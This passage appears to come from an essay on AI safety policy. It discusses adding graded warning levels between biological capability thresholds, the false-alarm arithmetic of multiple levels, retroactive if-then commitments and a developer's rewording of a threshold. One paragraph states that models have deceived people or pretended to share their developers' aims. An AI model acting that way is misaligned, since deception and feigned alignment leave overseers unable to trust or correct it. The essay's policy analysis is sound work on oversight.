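A single high threshold gives a forecast few chances to be tested. A proposal from June 2026 would add warning levels between the two biological thresholds. The reason is that a developer needs signs that a model could help with nearly every step towards a weapon to say it has crossed the upper threshold, but only has to point to one missing step to say it hasn't. The new levels would depend on measurements such as how much time a model saves experts or how often people have to correct it. Once a model reached a level, the developer would have to justify not adding protections.

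If Anthropic had registered a level at 10 working days of experts' time saved, Claude Opus 5.5 would have fallen short of it at 8.4 days, and the November model would have crossed it at 15 without reaching CB-2. Each level could have its own short-term forecast, which would give forecasters a track record much sooner. But adding levels also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five levels has an independent 10% chance of triggering needlessly, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

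Another proposal is for retroactive if-then commitments. People would imagine what they would have promised in 2020, such as to pause if AI models deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have now done things like this, so under the proposal companies should pause until safety researchers agree on a remedy and the companies have put it in place. The idea is useful against the habit of placing the danger just beyond whatever models can currently do. But anyone can imagine a past promise that supports their present view, so the method is close to the opposite of pre-registration.

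Written promises avoid this problem. Karnofsky's six tripwires date from December 2024, and companies' earlier policies are public. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May 2026 may well have improved it, but it also replaced a threshold that models had arguably crossed with one that they had not. A developer that rewords a threshold should publish a new forecast the same day, and the judges should report results under both wordings for at least a year.
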